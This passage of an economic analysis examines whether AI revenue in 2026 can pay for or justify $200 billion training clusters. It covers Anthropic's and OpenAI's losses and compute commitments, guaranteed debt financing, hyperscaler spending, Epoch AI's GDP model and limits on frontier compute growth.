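Labour includes the work of AI systems. If AI doubles the effective labour, progress becomes 1.46 times as fast with the same compute, or twice as fast if the company also doubles its compute. So the more useful AI becomes to researchers, the more a company gains from buying chips for their experiments, whatever the size of its final training runs.

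Epoch AI anticipated the objection about efficiency in *AI in 2030*, arguing that AI methods have already become more efficient by orders of magnitude while power use rose enormously, and that even the transformer, the design behind today's language models, did not change the trend. Davidson (2026) also points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many algorithmic improvements work better in larger runs. A company that discovers one therefore has a reason to scale up. At Anthropic, Epoch AI's argument has held for total spending, but for most models it has not held for the size of a training run.

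This weakens the link between the $200 billion cluster and the 10^29 FLOP model. A company whose best models need far smaller runs has no particular reason to use two million chips for a single run. It could spend the same $200 billion on many smaller clusters for experiments and inference. AI revenue would then still need to match a very large investment, but Epoch AI's forecast of training compute would be too high.

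## Whether revenue can pay for the investment or justify it

A company can earn enough to pay for a $200 billion cluster itself, or its sales can grow fast enough that lenders and shareholders agree to fund it. Epoch AI's argument depends mainly on the second. By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were raising money and signing contracts for far more than their sales could cover.

### Paying for a cluster out of sales

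A $200 billion cluster that lasts four years costs $50 billion a year. If its owner uses it only for research and spends 30% of revenue on research compute, the owner needs about $167 billion a year in revenue. The 30% is realistic for Anthropic, which spent 48% of its revenue on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026 and less than a third of its computing budget on inference in the first half of the year.

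On these assumptions, a company with $200 billion in sales could afford the cluster, so Epoch AI's comparison is less crude than it looks. But the $50 billion covers only the hardware. Each year, a $100 billion building that lasts fifteen years would add about $7 billion, running costs $8 billion, and interest at 5.75% another $7 billion. With these costs included, a company would need about $240 billion in yearly revenue. To reach that by mid-2030, Anthropic would have to grow about 40% a year from its third-quarter sales, and OpenAI about 50% a year from its September run rate.

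OpenAI and Anthropic would need about $480 billion between them to build a cluster each. Their combined revenue, $105 billion as of August 2026, would have to grow 46% a year for four years to reach that amount. Matching the price of a single cluster would take growth of only 17% a year. Google and Meta can instead pay for clusters out of their advertising income.

### Losses and commitments in the third quarter of 2026

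Anthropic came close to covering its costs. According to Makhana Mornings' *Anthropic results put compute contracts in focus* (2026), compute and infrastructure took 58% of its revenue, which works out to $9.8 billion. That spending rose 77% from $5.5 billion the quarter before, while revenue grew 47%, and an operating profit of $974 million became a loss of $567 million.

Two items account for the loss. Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing contracts, which Nolan reports cost it significantly more than its multi-year deals, and it took a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Without the donation charge, it would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion. Anthropic rents most of its chips, so its compute bill already includes what the owners charge for the hardware. At its 2026 size, its sales therefore roughly paid for its computing. Mowshowitz (2026)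 notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it.

OpenAI was far from that. In the third quarter, it had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion, according to documents seen by The Wall Street Journal and summarised in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). It spent about $2.09 for every dollar it took in, and investors' money covered slightly more than half of its costs. The loss fell from 150% of revenue in the second quarter to 109% in the third, but grew by $800 million in dollar terms.

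Anthropic's future bills are much larger than its present ones. By the end of September, it had committed to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that $69.8 billion of this is due by September 2027, a cumulative $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, and the rest by 2045. The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

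The first year's payments alone slightly exceed four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. To keep compute at 58% of revenue, the company would need about $120 billion in revenue in the year to September 2027. From then until the end of 2030, it owes about $116 billion a year, which at the same ratio requires yearly revenue of $200 billion. Anthropic has in effect made its finances depend on revenue similar to what Epoch AI projected.

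Anthropic will still have to pay most of its commitments if sales fall short. Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, reported that the company largely could not cancel them, when they stood at $518 billion. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and it raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Together these would cover about half of what it owes by the end of 2030.

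### Borrowing against future sales

The most detailed evidence on whether revenue growth persuades lenders comes from Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), a case study of nearly $50 billion in debt behind Anthropic's build-out. Anthropic announced the programme in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. About $34.5 billion of the debt is for chips, and the deal works as follows:

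1. Anthropic commits to lease more than 1 gigawatt of computing systems for five years. The systems use TPUs, Google's own AI chips.
2. AI XPV Platform, a company that exists only for this deal (a special-purpose company), borrows the money from investors. Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo lead the group.
3. The special-purpose company buys the systems and leases them to Anthropic. It draws the loans in about sixteen stages as equipment arrives, so the debt never far exceeds the value of the equipment behind it.
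4. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and repay the loans.
5. If Anthropic stops paying, the chip company Broadcom, which profits from TPU sales, can take over the lease or arrange to sell the equipment. If the sale brings in too little to repay the guaranteed loans, Broadcom pays the difference, up to a reported $29 billion.

The loans come in three classes, or tranches. The A1 and A2 lenders get their money back before the B lenders.

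| Tranche | Amount | Interest | Broadcom guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

B lenders charge 2.75 percentage points more interest than A2 lenders. Part of that gap is compensation for being repaid after the other lenders, so Epoch AI treats it as an upper limit on what the guarantee is worth. On $24 billion, that is at most $660 million a year, which is small compared with Anthropic's spending on compute. The guarantee may have affected how much investors lent more than the interest rate they charged, since nobody knows whether they would have lent $30 billion without it.

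The other $15.2 billion is for five data centres with a combined capacity of 1.43 gigawatts. At each site, a project company borrows money to build the data centre, then rents it to Fluidstack, a cloud company that leases the capacity to Anthropic. Google covers part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent. Even with this support and a promise from the developer TeraWulf to complete the buildings, the $3.2 billion loan for the Lake Mariner site carries 7.75% interest. The case study's explanation is that lenders are still charging for possible construction delays and for the limits on Google's support.

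Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth. The timing supports this, because investors arranged much of the debt in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply. They lent about 5.5 times its annualised revenue at the time of the announcement. At that ratio, a company could borrow $200 billion with annualised revenue of $36 billion, which both OpenAI and Anthropic had passed by the autumn. This partly answers Edelman and Ho's worry that investors must commit while revenue still looks too small.

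But only $4.5 billion of the debt, or 9%, came without a supplier's support. Most lenders were relying at least partly on Broadcom or Google, so the case study is weaker evidence that Anthropic's own revenue growth persuaded them. The financing is also hard to repeat at a much larger scale. Broadcom, Apollo and the investment firm Blackstone describe the chip deal as the start of a platform for more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. At that deal's price per gigawatt, 20 gigawatts would take up to $690 billion of debt, and Broadcom would have to guarantee about $580 billion of it to give lenders the same protection. Broadcom's exposure on earlier leases falls as Anthropic pays them off, but lenders might still doubt a guarantee of that size.

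Shareholders have no guarantee like the one that protects the lenders. Investors bought $81.3 billion of new Anthropic shares after seeing its slowing growth, operating loss and commitments. Their purchase is better evidence for Epoch AI's argument than the guaranteed debt is.

### Suppliers, hyperscalers and the revenue they need

Critics of the build-out worry that suppliers are financing their own customers, which can make demand look stronger than it is. According to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic through convertible notes (loans that turn into shares), has an option to invest up to $5 billion more, and offers a credit facility that opens as Amazon delivers computing capacity. Anthropic has committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Amazon can count that spending as revenue even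 if some of the money came from Amazon.

Excluding the credit facility, whose size is unclear, Amazon's notes and option would cover at most 13% of the commitment, so Anthropic must find most of the money elsewhere. The guarantees are more troubling, because if Anthropic failed, Google and Broadcom would lose a large customer just as lenders called on their guarantees. Used AI chips would probably also sell for little, since the most likely cause of such a failure is a fall in demand for AI computing.

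AI spending is also straining the hyperscalers' own resources. Capital spending on AI, nearly $1 trillion a year in 2026, took most of the operating profits of the companies leading the build-out, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Their spending has been growing about 70% a year. If that continues, and if spending takes two thirds of operating profits now and profits grow 20% a year, it will take 94% of profits next year and exceed them the year after. Depreciation reduces profits without using cash, so the companies have somewhat more to spend than their profits suggest. But at these rates they would soon have to borrow heavily or slow their spending.

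The consultancy Bain & Company estimated in its *Technology Report 2025* that meeting the demand for computing in 2030 would take about $500 billion of capital spending a year, and that the industry would need $2 trillion in annual revenue to sustain this. Bain expected revenue to fall $800 billion short. Capital spending in 2026 was already about twice Bain's figure for 2030, and sustaining it would take $4 trillion in annual revenue at the same ratio. The generative AI industry's annualised revenue was about $175 billion in June.

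Bain's ratio is a much harder test than Epoch AI's, and partly unfair. It describes a business that can sustain its spending, whereas companies in a build-out spend ahead of sales. Much of the hardware also earns revenue that doesn't appear in AI companies' sales. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing power used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Some of the rest ran systems that choose advertisements and social media posts. Even so, the gap is so wide that AI revenue can't yet be paying for the build-out as a whole.

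### What AI would have to be worth

Whether investors are right to wait depends on how much AI eventually adds to the economy. Epoch AI estimates this with a model in which workers divide their time among many tasks, and AI raises output in some of them. Epoch AI assumes that the tasks advanced AI could speed up are those that can be done remotely, which make up about 34% of work in the US.

The tasks partly depend on one another. A software company that doubles its programming but not its sales effort won't double its revenue, so the gain to the economy is smaller than the gain in the tasks themselves. Epoch AI tries both weak and strong versions of this dependence, which is why its results are ranges:

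| Change in remote-compatible tasks | Gain in GDP |
|---|---|
| Output doubles in 10% of them | 1–2% |
| Output rises 10% in half of them | about 1% |
| Output doubles in half of them | 6–10% |

A simple formula gives similar results. If output rises by a factor m in a share s of all tasks, and labour receives a share a of national income, then

GDP is multiplied by about m^(s × a)

Ten percent of remote-compatible tasks is 3.4% of all tasks. With labour's share at 60%, doubling output on those tasks multiplies total output by 2^(0.034 × 0.6), a gain of 1.4%. Doubling output on half of the remote-compatible tasks raises the gain to 7.3%.

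To simplify its projection, Epoch AI assumes that computing for automated work costs little compared with wages, and that human workers keep doing their existing tasks even when they could move to more valuable ones. It includes Baumol effects, in which tasks that are hard to automate become more important and slow growth, but leaves out Engel effects, in which people spend their higher incomes on services where productivity grows slowly. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the two effects together reduced US growth by about 25% between 1948 and 2014. A reduction of that size would not change its conclusions much.

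The economist Daron Acemoglu reached a much lower figure in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), estimating that AI would raise total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) by no more than 0.66% over ten years. His framework is closely related to Epoch AI's, so they disagree mostly about the assumptions. Acemoglu assumed that AI would affect about 4.6% of tasks within the decade, more than the 3.4% in Epoch AI's smallest case, but would save only about 27% of the labour cost of each. He based the savings estimate on experiments with the AI tools of 2023, which helped people write and answer customers. Those experiments are a poor guide to 2030 because AI agents can complete a day's programming on their own. Acemoglu's doubts about how quickly firms can put AI to use have held up better.

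Epoch AI describes a gain of 1–2% as "trillions of dollars". That is true only for the whole world, where the gain would be worth about $1 trillion to $2 trillion a year. In the US, the source of the 34% figure, it would be worth about $300 billion to $700 billion. AI companies would receive only part of the gain, because competition passes much of it to customers through lower prices. To pay for a cluster each, OpenAI and Anthropic would need revenue equal to a quarter to a half of the worldwide gain. That would be a large share for two companies, but it would be manageable if AI doubled output in half of remote-compatible tasks.

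The model also has no timetable. Epoch AI argues that investors may spend long before the benefits arrive, and gives the dotcom boom as an example. Investment in information technology reached hundreds of billions of dollars in 1999, and online sales reached a similar level only around 2010, despite the crash in between. This shows that a technology can eventually justify the money spent on it, but many people who invested in 1999 had lost their money long before 2010. Anthropic's chip lease lasts five years, so a ten-year wait for revenue would last as long as two such leases.

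### Nvidia's sales have outrun the forecast

Nvidia's revenue has far exceeded the $200 billion a year that Epoch AI inferred from its share price. It reached $115.8 billion in one quarter, or $463 billion annualized, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026). Growth of 103% implies revenue of about $57 billion in the same quarter of 2025, so Nvidia's annualized revenue was already above $200 billion when Epoch AI published its forecast.

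Shareholders were therefore right about demand for chips, and if anything too cautious. But Epoch AI's further guess, that spending on AI services would exceed Nvidia's sales, hasn't come true. Nvidia's revenue in the autumn of 2026 was running at more than twice the generative AI industry's annualised revenue in June. This doesn't prove that buyers have overspent, because some of the chips are used for other work and all of them should earn money for several years. Still, Nvidia's success is evidence that investors are willing to pay, and we can infer little from it about whether AI revenue can repay them.

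### When the frontier companies run out of room

Even if investors are willing to pay, the leading companies' compute may not keep growing fourfold a year. Josh You argued in Epoch AI's May 2026 newsletter that it has grown so fast partly because these companies have taken a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's total roughly tripled in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably had 15–20% of the total at the end of 2025.

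In You's illustration, the two companies start with a combined 20% of the world's compute. If their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, their share grows by a third each year. It doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. If four or five companies grow this fast, they will hold all the world's compute sooner, and from then on their compute can grow only as fast as the world's total.

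Capital spending would have to more than double every year to keep that total growing fourfold annually, even with better chips. You starts from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, which would reach $8 trillion in 2030 if it doubled every year. That is nearly 8% of the world's present output. In Epoch AI's GDP model, AI adds about that much to the economy when it doubles output in half of all remote-compatible tasks, so the whole gain would go into building more computing power. You concludes that spending could keep growing this fast only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically. Without that speedup, he still doesn't expect progress to stop abruptly, because even constant spending would add chips for years and companies could keep training new models with the compute they had.
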